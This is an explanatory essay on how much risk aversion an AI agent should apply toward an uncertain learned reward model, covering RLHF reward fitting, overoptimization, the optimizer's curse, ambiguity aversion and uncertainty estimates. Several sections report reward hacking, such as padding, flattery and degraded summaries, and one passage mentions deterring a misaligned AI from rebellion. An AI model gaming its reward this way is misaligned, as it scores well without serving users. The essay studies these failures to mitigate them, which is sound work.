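# How much risk aversion an agent should take toward its own uncertain reward model

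## What it means to be cautious about a learned reward

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, partly with a *reward model*, which gives a numerical score to an output or an action. They use one because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Developers collect such judgements, from people or other sources, fit the reward model to them, and train the AI system to score well. The reward model estimates the *true reward*, which the system never observes.

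A learned reward model's estimates are sometimes wrong, and training pushes the agent toward the outputs that the model overrates. One remedy is to lower the score wherever the estimate is uncertain. An agent that does this is *risk-averse*, or *pessimistic*, toward its own reward model. If the reduction is too small, the agent still favors overrated outputs, but if it is too large, the agent avoids all unfamiliar outputs, including good ones.

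### Fitting the reward model

The usual way to learn a reward is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, without a score or any measure of how strong the preference was.

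To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

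Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons therefore determine only differences in reward, and a score of zero has no particular meaning. The fit also has no error bar, which is the starting point of *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). So a score of 4 for a kind of answer that annotators judged thousands of times looks the same as a score of 4 for a kind they never saw.

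### Training a policy on the score

A *policy* is the AI system regarded as a rule for acting: π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Developers could train it to maximize the expected score and nothing else, but the policy might then drift a long way from its sensible starting point and exploit the reward model's weak spots. So they add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The policy maximizes, on average over prompts,

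E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

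Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, as given in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), and it makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check the solution by solving it for r and substituting the result into the objective, which leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). This is largest when π equals π*.

The exponential magnifies differences in reward, especially when β is small. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one of them scores two points higher. The trained policy favours the higher-scoring response by about 7 to 1 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.2. These ratios are the same even if the two-point difference is an error in the reward model.

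### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining a high score from the reward model without a matching gain in true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which true reward must fall as the score rises. Padding and flattery are familiar forms.

A milder case reached the public in ChatGPT, which used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT‑5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage playful language in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit then spread to answers where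 nobody had selected that personality.

Past a certain point, more training against the same reward model makes the outputs worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured this by training policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the KL coefficient to get different degrees of optimization, and having labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. The heavily optimized summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Posts about a broken fridge and a password left saved on a work computer got summaries in much the same words, so the policy had evidently learned a style that the reward model overrated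 regardless of topic.

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. Its score counted as the truth, and its judgements served as training data for smaller reward models. Then they optimized against the small models and watched the gold score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the top scorer, the gold score followed

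d(α − γd),

with α and γ fitted constants. That is a parabola: true reward peaks at d = α/(2γ) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and it held up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. The result makes sense, though, because a KL penalty increases with distance whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance.

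More data fixes the problem only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. They tested the dependence on M by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that five-hundredfold range, √log M rises by only 40%. For their smallest reward models, a plain log M fits about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root. In either case, developers will be optimizing against flawed reward models for the foreseeable future.

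### Reward uncertainty and outcome randomness

Being cautious about a learned reward means accounting for *reward uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty), which is doubt over which reward function is right. Most work on risk-sensitive control instead deals with *outcome randomness* (aleatoric uncertainty), where the agent knows the reward function but how much reward it gets depends on chance.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, which involves two kinds of uncertainty. Each flip reduces the observer's uncertainty about the bias, but the next flip remains just as random.

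When an agent acts many times, random outcomes average out, but a flaw in its reward model does not, because it affects every response of the same kind. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 responses, and a separate flip of a fair coin decides whether each one earns 10 or 0. The total will be close to 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 158. If a single flip before training instead decided whether all responses of this style are worth 10 or 0, the total would be either 10,000 or 0. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the averaging-out of outcomes over many runs as a reason to be neutral about outcome randomness while guarding against an uncertain model.

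Another difference is that an agent that searches a huge number of responses for the highest score will tend to find ones that the reward model overrates, whereas a player can't change the odds of a fair die by thinking harder. The mathematics of risk-sensitive control still applies, since its formulas accept any probability distribution, but using it here needs a new justification.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) gives separate formulas for aversion to outcome randomness and aversion to epistemic uncertainty. Both use a concave utility function U, which counts losses more heavily than equal gains. An agent averse to outcome randomness applies U to the reward it collects and then averages. An agent averse to epistemic uncertainty computes its expected reward under each candidate model of the world, applies U to those expectations, and averages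 over the candidates. The second calculation is the relevant one for a chatbot because, as Hahami and colleagues note, the words a language model chooses fully determine the resulting text, so the uncertainty is about the reward.

### Certainty equivalent and risk parameter

The agent needs a *posterior* for this calculation, which is a probability distribution over what the true reward might be, given the data seen so far. In a simple case, a response has a true reward of 10 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 5.

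The *certainty equivalent* of this response is the sure reward that the agent values equally. A risk-neutral agent would trade the response for a sure reward of at least 5. A risk-averse agent would accept less, and how much less depends on its *risk parameter*, a. Zero means risk-neutral, and larger values mean more caution. With the exponential utility that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use (their β is −a), the certainty equivalent is −(1/a) log E[exp(−a r)], known as the entropic rule. It gives the following results for the coin flip.

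| Risk parameter a | Certainty equivalent of a coin flip between 10 and 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| very large | close to 0 |

Suppose the agent also has a dull response that is certainly worth 3. With both responses unchanged, the agent takes the gamble at a = 0.1 and the dull response at a = 0.5, switching near a = 0.18. Because the unit of a is one over reward, the value 0.18 is meaningful only for a fixed scale of scores.

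### Where the idea entered AI safety

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) brought this kind of caution into AI safety. In its setting, an engineer writes a reward function by hand, with no annotators, for a robot that must reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight through.

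"Inverse Reward Design" treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. It assumes that the better the behaviour a reward function produces *in the environment she had in mind*, judged by her true standards, the more likely she is to write it. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a posterior over true rewards. This posterior is informative about grass and dirt but leaves the value of lava highly uncertain, because every possible value would have led to the same behaviour in an environment without lava.

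"Inverse Reward Design," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, notes that maximizing expected reward over a posterior is equivalent to planning with the posterior's mean, so the uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. The paper therefore adds risk aversion as a separate step. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the path whose reward, relative to a chosen comparison point, is best under the worst of them. In small grid worlds, this kept the robot away from lava much more often than following the stated reward literally did. It did worse when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The paper acknowledges the drawback that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

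They called the worst case a simple approach and left the comparison with other kinds of risk aversion to future work, so a developer who wants to use the idea now has to make those choices. The first is whether the agent should be risk-averse at all, given that the mean already weighs every possibility by its probability. If it should, it needs a measure of its uncertainty, and a bad measure will penalize the wrong outputs. The developer then has to choose a formula that turns uncertainty into a penalty, and a risk parameter that still works when the reward scale changes or the posterior has a long tail of very bad possibilities. When the agent acts over many steps, the penalty must also not lead it to abandon a plan it earlier judged best. Finally, the developer has to find out whether the penalty reduces reward hacking in practice, and whether an agent that avoids uncertainty can still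 collect the data that would resolve it.

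## Whether any risk aversion is justified

An agent has no reason to be risk-averse toward its reward model if the reward measures value and the posterior is right. Anyone who wants to justify risk aversion must therefore deny one of those conditions or appeal to the attitudes toward risk of the people the agent serves. The most convincing argument for risk aversion is that the posterior is wrong.

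### The case for risk neutrality

Under the expected-utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and picked the gamble with the highest average utility. Gambles also define the utility scale, so if a person is indifferent between some outcome and a coin flip between utilities of 10 and 0, that outcome has a utility of 5. Someone who prefers a sure $4 million to a coin flip for $10 million has a utility that rises more and more slowly with money. Their utilities already reflect this caution, so an agent that also marks down the average utility for risk counts it twice.

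If reward is utility, the agent should rank responses by their posterior mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the same holds for policies, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose a policy gives response A 30% of the time and response B 70%. Its value is 0.3 r(A) + 0.7 r(B) under each candidate reward function, so its mean value is 0.3 times A's mean reward plus 0.7 times B's. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) states the general result as a lemma. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the policy with the highest mean reward minimizes expected regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy for the true reward function. In *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025), the decision-maker ranks policies by estimated value minus a multiple of the standard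 error, and a risk-neutral decision-maker sets that multiple to zero.

### The optimizer's curse

The highest scores tend to be overestimates, which seems like a reason to mark them down. The same problem occurs in auctions for oil leases, where the winner has probably overestimated the oil. Bidders call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

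*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for a single decision-maker comparing options. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart. When the options are spaced one unit apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. The paper first reported 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

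Reward-model scores are noisy too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that identically configured reward models gave widely varying scores to the same text. The curse therefore applies to these scores, but risk aversion is the wrong way to correct for it.

If ten options have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and each estimate adds an independent standard normal error, the estimates have a variance of 2. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Only half the variance in the estimates comes from the true values, so the true value of the option with the highest estimate averages half as much, about 1.09. An agent that knows this halves every estimate, which gives the posterior mean. Its forecast for the option it chooses then averages 1.09,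 the same as that option's true value, without any risk aversion.

Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) makes the related point that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, and that the decision itself may be fine. A variance penalty would not improve the choice either, because all ten options have a posterior variance of 1/2. The penalty would lower every estimate equally and make the forecast too low.

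The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar response scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar one scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 3. With the same prior as before, Bayes' rule divides each score by one plus its error variance. The posterior means are 1 and 0.3, so the agent picks the familiar response. This resembles risk aversion, but the Bayesian correction moves both high and low scores toward the prior mean. It would raise an unfamiliar response's score of −3 to −0.3, whereas a penalty for uncertainty would lower it further.

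The correction works for any number of options. Given the data, each option's expected true value is its posterior mean, including the one the agent picks. If the posterior were correct, an agent could search 60,000 responses for the highest posterior mean, and the chosen response's true value would not, on average, fall short of that estimate.

### When the posterior is wrong

No developer has a correct posterior over rewards. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the Bayesian correction fails if the agent's prior differs from the distribution the true values come from. Misjudging the noise has a similar effect. In the ten-option case, an agent that puts the error standard deviation at 0.5 multiplies each estimate by 0.8 when it should multiply by 0.5. It expects about 1.74 from the option it picks and still gets 1.09.

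*Supervised Reward Inference* proves a theorem that favours using the mean reward, but also reports that the estimated mean can fail in practice. Its method trains a neural network to infer reward functions from behaviour, including demonstrations by simulated robot arms. The theorem shows that the resulting policies approach the best possible ones as the training data grow without limit. With limited data, the method sometimes inferred hackable reward functions when the labelled examples did not cover all the regions a policy might explore.

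A variance penalty can correct some mistakes that an agent makes when it underestimates its uncertainty. Suppose the familiar response again scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 1, and the unfamiliar one now scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 3. The correct posterior means are 1 and 0.4. An agent that puts the second standard deviation at only 1.5 computes a mean of 1.23 for the unfamiliar response and wrongly picks it. But the agent also computes a higher posterior variance for that response, 0.69 against 0.5, so the variance rule with a risk parameter above 2.4 reverses the mistake. If the agent had put both standard deviations at 1, the two variances would be equal and no variance penalty would help. Hahami and colleagues warn that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the posterior behind it. The penalty can help even if the posterior understates the uncertainty,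 as long as the posterior variance is higher where the scores are less reliable.

A Bayesian would say that the developer should repair the posterior instead of making the agent risk-averse. That is better advice when the developer knows what is wrong with the posterior. Robust control is meant for cases where the developer doesn't know. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, present it as a tool for a decision-maker who distrusts their own model. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, argue that a real economy is too complex for anyone to list all the possible models, let alone assign each a probability. They compare the aim to programming a rocket to land close to its target even if the equations of motion are somewhat off, rather than to hit the target exactly if the equations are right and go completely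 astray if they are wrong.

The planner gets this robustness by imagining an adversary who can perturb the model within a set limit, and choosing the policy that does best against those perturbations. The adversary can do the most damage within that limit where forecast errors are largest, so the planner is most cautious there. When the reward is uncertain, the adversary shifts probability toward low rewards and is penalized for moving away from the posterior. The resulting formula belongs with the discussion of which penalty to choose.

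QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* analyzes a standard class of economic problems in which this game and risk aversion produce identical decisions but have different interpretations. A developer can therefore be neutral about risk and still use a risk-averse formula to protect against a bad posterior, and a little of this protection gives up little expected reward.

But the adversary is an extra assumption that does not follow from Bayes' rule. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule, by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over the posterior. The effective reward becomes β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. For the coin flip between rewards of 10 and 0, with β = 1, it is 9.31, compared with a mean of 5. The rule in effect uses exp(r/β) as the utility, which favours gambles. Someone who thinks reward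 itself measures value has no reason to accept this rule, but its derivation shows that being Bayesian about the reward does not by itself lead to pessimism.

### Losses missing from the reward scale

The reward may also fail to measure value. A Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably annotators prefer one response to another, which is a poor guide to how much better that response is. Suppose annotators prefer a good answer to a rude one 95% of the time, and prefer it just as often to one that leads a student to delete the only copy of a thesis. Both bad answers then score about three points below the good one, though the second does far more damage, and the damage is permanent.

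Irreversibility alone doesn't justify risk aversion if the reward includes the loss an irreversible action can cause. For example, an agent might face an irreversible action worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, and be able to ask which it is without losing any reward. A risk-neutral agent would ask first, because acting at once is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth 5 because the agent can skip the action in the bad case.

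If the reward omits the worst losses, true utility may fall increasingly fast as the score drops. Utility is then a concave function of the score, and an agent maximizing expected utility should penalize uncertainty. But the penalty protects only against responses the agent is unsure about. The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" avoided lava because its posterior over lava's value was wide. An agent that is confident that an answer that deletes a user's thesis is only three points worse applies almost no penalty, and would accept a 10% chance of giving it for any sure gain above 0.3 points. Developers can deal with known dangers better by adding the loss to the reward or ruling out the action. Risk aversion is more useful for dangers that nobody foresaw, provided the agent's posterior over their value is wide.

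### Ambiguity aversion

The remaining argument is that people dislike unknown odds, and that an agent acting for them should respect this. The evidence begins with thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In one, urn A holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and urn B holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A subject picks an urn and a colour, and wins if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Giordani and Söderlind report that most people choose urn A, although anyone who thinks one colour is more common in urn B should prefer B, and everyone else should be indifferent.

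A second version is harder to reconcile with any set of probabilities. An urn holds 120 balls: 40 are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". The first choice implies that black is more probable than red, and the second implies the reverse. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*.

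Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe such preferences with the formula

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

Here f is a bet, u is the utility of its payoff, and π is one candidate set of odds. The decision-maker calculates the bet's expected utility under each π, applies the function φ to each result, and averages over the candidates with weights μ. This is ordinary expected utility if φ is a straight line, and the decision-maker is ambiguity-averse if φ is concave. With φ(x) = −(1/α) exp(−αx), the aversion is the same at every level of utility. Klibanoff and colleagues treat the worst-case rule as the extreme case, where aversion is infinite.

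It reproduces Ellsberg's choices in an example where the 80 balls are either all red or all yellow, with equal weight on each possibility, and a winning bet yields 10 units of utility. The last column shows V converted back into a certainty equivalent.

| Bet | If all 80 are red | If all 80 are yellow | Average | Certainty equivalent at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
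| Red | 6.67 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.32 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 10 | 6.67 | 4.65 |

This is the entropic rule with a = α, applied to each bet's expected utility under the candidate odds. With candidate reward functions in place of the candidate odds, it becomes the calculation Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use for epistemic uncertainty. The model also separates beliefs (μ) from attitude (φ), so a developer could in principle fit the posterior to data and set the caution to suit the users. Epstein (2010) disputes that the model achieves this separation in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*.

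Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a separate proposal, to train AIs to be risk-averse about the money and computing power they control. Such an AI would prefer, for example, a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. The aim is for a misaligned AI to accept modest pay rather than gamble on rebellion. An AI could have this kind of risk aversion without any uncertainty about its reward.

Whether an agent should copy its users' ambiguity aversion depends partly on why they have it. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that it is a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so people learn to avoid such bets, and they keep avoiding them in experiments with urns that nobody has rigged. If this is right, users who understood the situation would not want an agent to copy the habit.

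A reward model under heavy optimization is more like the rigged bet, because training favors the responses that the model overrates. But a correct posterior would already account for this bias. Suspicion is reasonable because the posterior is probably wrong, which is already the argument from misspecification, so the argument from users' tastes adds little.

### Refusing free information

The main objection to ambiguity aversion arises when the agent can learn something before it chooses. An agent with α = 0.5 prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", by 6.67 to 4.65. Suppose that before it chooses, someone offers to tell it, for free, whether the ball is yellow.

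If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent updates its weights from 1/2 each to 3/4 on the urn with 80 red balls and 1/4 on the urn with 80 yellow ones. Its certainty equivalents become 2.57 for red and 3.89 for black, so it switches to black. Its plan then amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which it valued at only 4.65 before looking. An agent that foresees the switch would pay up to 2.02 not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

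An agent that does not foresee that it will switch bets can end up worse off in every case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an agent that pays a small fee for information, switches, and ends up with the bet on "black or yellow", which it could have had without paying. Their examples use the worst-case rule, but they argue that the problem affects ambiguity-averse preferences in general. They think a rational person who saw these consequences would be embarrassed and give up the original choices.

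Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent declines free information because it values commitment, not because it is averse to information as such. Accepting the information also means choosing later, when the agent's preferences will have changed. If the agent could bind itself to a complete plan in advance, free information could never hurt, because it could plan to ignore the information.

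Siniscalchi's title refers to three properties that a theory cannot fully combine: allowing any attitude to ambiguity, judging each choice only by what can still happen, and sticking to earlier plans. Siniscalchi gives up sticking to earlier plans and has the agent plan around its own future choices. Another approach discards beliefs that would upset the original plan, so the agent no longer judges choices only by what can still happen. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, such an agent may bet on red or on black depending on a cost it has already paid, even though that cost changes neither the odds nor the difference between the two bets. A third approach restricts the agent's beliefs and the information it can receive so that its preferences never reverse. With the three-colour urn, this works if the agent learns whether the ball is black but fails if it learns whether the ball is yellow.

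Siniscalchi has a good answer to the charge of irrationality, at least for a person who has thought these consequences through and kept the same preferences. A developer choosing a risk parameter is in a different position, because the agent has no settled preferences to respect. Giving up reward to avoid information is a serious defect in an agent that is supposed to find out what people want. The problem arises in longer tasks, though not when a chatbot writes a single reply with no chance to learn anything first. In those longer tasks, a developer who wants the penalty as insurance also needs a way to limit plan reversals.

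## Measuring how uncertain the reward model is

A penalty for uncertainty works only if the uncertainty estimate is higher where the scores are less reliable. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide such an estimate, so the developer has to add one. They can train several reward models and compare their scores, put a Bayesian posterior on the last layer, train the model to predict a distribution of rewards, or measure how far a response is from the responses in its training data.

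### Separately trained reward models

The simplest method is to train an *ensemble* of K reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The average of their scores estimates the reward, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Developers hope the models will agree on familiar responses, because the comparisons constrain those scores, and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the scores depend more on the seed.

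A full ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one model. Developers can reduce this by letting the members share most of a network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, covers three ways to do this. The first gives each member a small head on top of the same frozen language model. The second gives each member a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of trainable changes to a shared model's weights. The third, *dropout*, uses one network and switches off random parts of its final features on each pass. But members that share more of a network are also likely to share more of its mistakes.

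Five members also give a poor estimate of the variance. If the scores of K members are independent draws from a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for K = 5. With a true variance of 1, the estimate from five members falls below 0.12 or above 2.8 one time in twenty. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take 201 members. The estimated standard deviation has roughly half the relative error of the variance.

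Optimization makes this noise more harmful. An agent that searches many responses for the best penalized score will tend to pick ones whose variance the ensemble underestimates, which is the optimizer's curse applied to the penalty.

### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer gets a spread of rewards from one model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features z, which the rest of the network computes from the prompt and response, by a list of weights θ, so that r = θᵀz. The developer freezes the rest of the network and asks which weights are plausible given the comparisons. The prior for each weight is normal, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The *Laplace approximation* then fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, using the curvature of the log posterior at that point. The result is

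H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, and u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The sum runs over the comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so evenly matched responses get the largest weight, 1/4. H⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of θ, and u is the standard deviation of the response's reward.

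Suppose a model has two features and is trained on 1,000 comparisons, all close calls, in which the responses differ by one unit in the first feature and never differ in the second. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 251 and 1. The estimated reward has a standard deviation of 0.06 for a response one unit along the first feature, and 1 for a response one unit along the second. The data contain no information about the second feature's value, just as the robot's data in "Inverse Reward Design" contain none about the value of lava.

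The method needs little computation. Each score takes one pass through the network and a matrix multiplication that scales with the square of the number of features. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds the posterior to a reward model after training, on a head with only about 512 parameters.

This method misses uncertainty in the frozen network. If a correct proof and a plausible but wrong one have nearly the same features, no choice of θ separates them, and the posterior can assign low uncertainty to both. To save computation, *RewardUQ* also leaves w out of the formula, which treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Where the data outweigh the prior, this cuts u by half or more, so a developer would have to rescale u before using it in a penalty.

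*RewardUQ* trained all four designs (heads, adapters, dropout and the Bayesian last layer) on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset. The two methods that use frozen features did much better when the starting model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. These tests used fixed datasets, so they don't show which estimate stays reliable when a policy optimizes against it.

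### Quantile and distributional models

Some reward models output a whole distribution. Hahami and colleagues cite Dorka (2024), who learns the distribution by *quantile regression* and trains the policy on its lower quantiles, and Sun and colleagues (2025), who extend the Bradley–Terry model to produce distributions. In quantile regression, the network outputs several numbers, such as the 10th percentile and the median of the ratings a response would get. For the 10th percentile, the training loss penalizes overshooting a rating nine times as heavily as undershooting it by the same amount, so the network learns to output a value that about a tenth of the ratings fall below. This takes one network and one pass, so it needs little more compute than an ordinary reward model.

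However, the spread such a model learns is largely the spread of the labels. If half of 10,000 annotators like blunt feedback and half dislike it, the distribution is wide even though the developer knows the average precisely, and more data will not narrow it. A penalty on this spread steers the agent away from controversial answers. The model can also give a narrow distribution to a response unlike anything in the data, because the network extrapolates the width just as it extrapolates the mean.

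*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates two sources of spread in the reward. It represents ambiguity in people's preferences with random features and the model's own uncertainty with random last-layer weights. A penalty for reward uncertainty should include only the model's own uncertainty.

### Distance from familiar responses

A developer can also skip the reward and measure how unusual a response is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a reward model that first compresses each response into a short vector h, typically of 64 to 256 numbers. The training objective favours vectors that predict the annotators' choices and penalizes any other information they carry, an arrangement known as an *information bottleneck*. In this compressed space, the responses that GPT‑4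 labelled as reward hacking lay far from the responses of the policy before reinforcement learning. The distance is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of h over the starting policy's responses. This *Mahalanobis distance* counts in standard deviations, so a two-unit deviation counts as 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and as 4 along one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy then maximizes r − γD, and γ = 0.1 worked best.

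Miao and colleagues first found this penalty by experiment and then derived it as a form of pessimism. They assume that the reward is linear, r = θᵀh, and write θ̂ for the weights that best fit the comparisons. A standard bound puts the true weights inside an ellipsoid around θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ S (θ − θ̂) ≤ B.

Here S is the sum of (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ over the comparisons. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the compared responses differed more often.

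The next step replaces S with S₀, the sum of hhᵀ over the starting policy's responses, which requires no comparisons. If both responses in every pair are independent draws from the starting policy, and h averages zero, the cross terms in S vanish on average, so S is about twice S₀. The constant factor only changes B.

The agent now assumes the worst weights in the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any of them gives to a response is

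θ̂ᵀh − √B · √(hᵀS₀⁻¹h).

If we measure h from the starting policy's average μ and absorb the constants into γ, the second term becomes γD. Apart from the centring on μ, this term has the same form as the standard deviation u from the Bayesian last layer.

The penalty is more pessimistic than the objective it comes from. The worst case should be a single θ for the whole policy, but the formula uses a separate θ for each response, and the paper's derivation treats the two as equal. If a policy gives two responses with opposite vectors, h and −h, equally often, the errors cancel under any single θ, but the formula lowers the reward for both.

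In tests on Llama2‑7B with GPT‑4 as the judge, adding the penalty to the same reward model won 28.2% of comparisons and lost 24.2% on helpfulness prompts, and won 39.2% and lost 16.3% on harmlessness prompts. The rest were ties. Calculating the distance takes little compute because the developer can store μ and Σ in advance, but the method needs a specially trained reward model. Miao and colleagues did not see the same outlier pattern in standard reward models.

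Distance also measures how unfamiliar a response is, which is different from how wrong the reward model is about it. A distance-based penalty therefore lowers the score of a good new idea and misses an overrated response with ordinary features. Other novelty measures, such as a second network's error in predicting the reward model's features, have the same limit.

### When every member is wrong

Suppose five ensemble members all give 6 to an answer written as a list, although it is worth only 2. A plain answer is worth 4, and the members score it 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. A risk-neutral agent prefers the list by 2 points. The list's lead grows to 2.2 under the entropic rule with a = 1, and to 3 under the worst-case rule. No risk parameter can correct the mistake, and a larger one increases the list's lead, because the members disagree only about the better answer.

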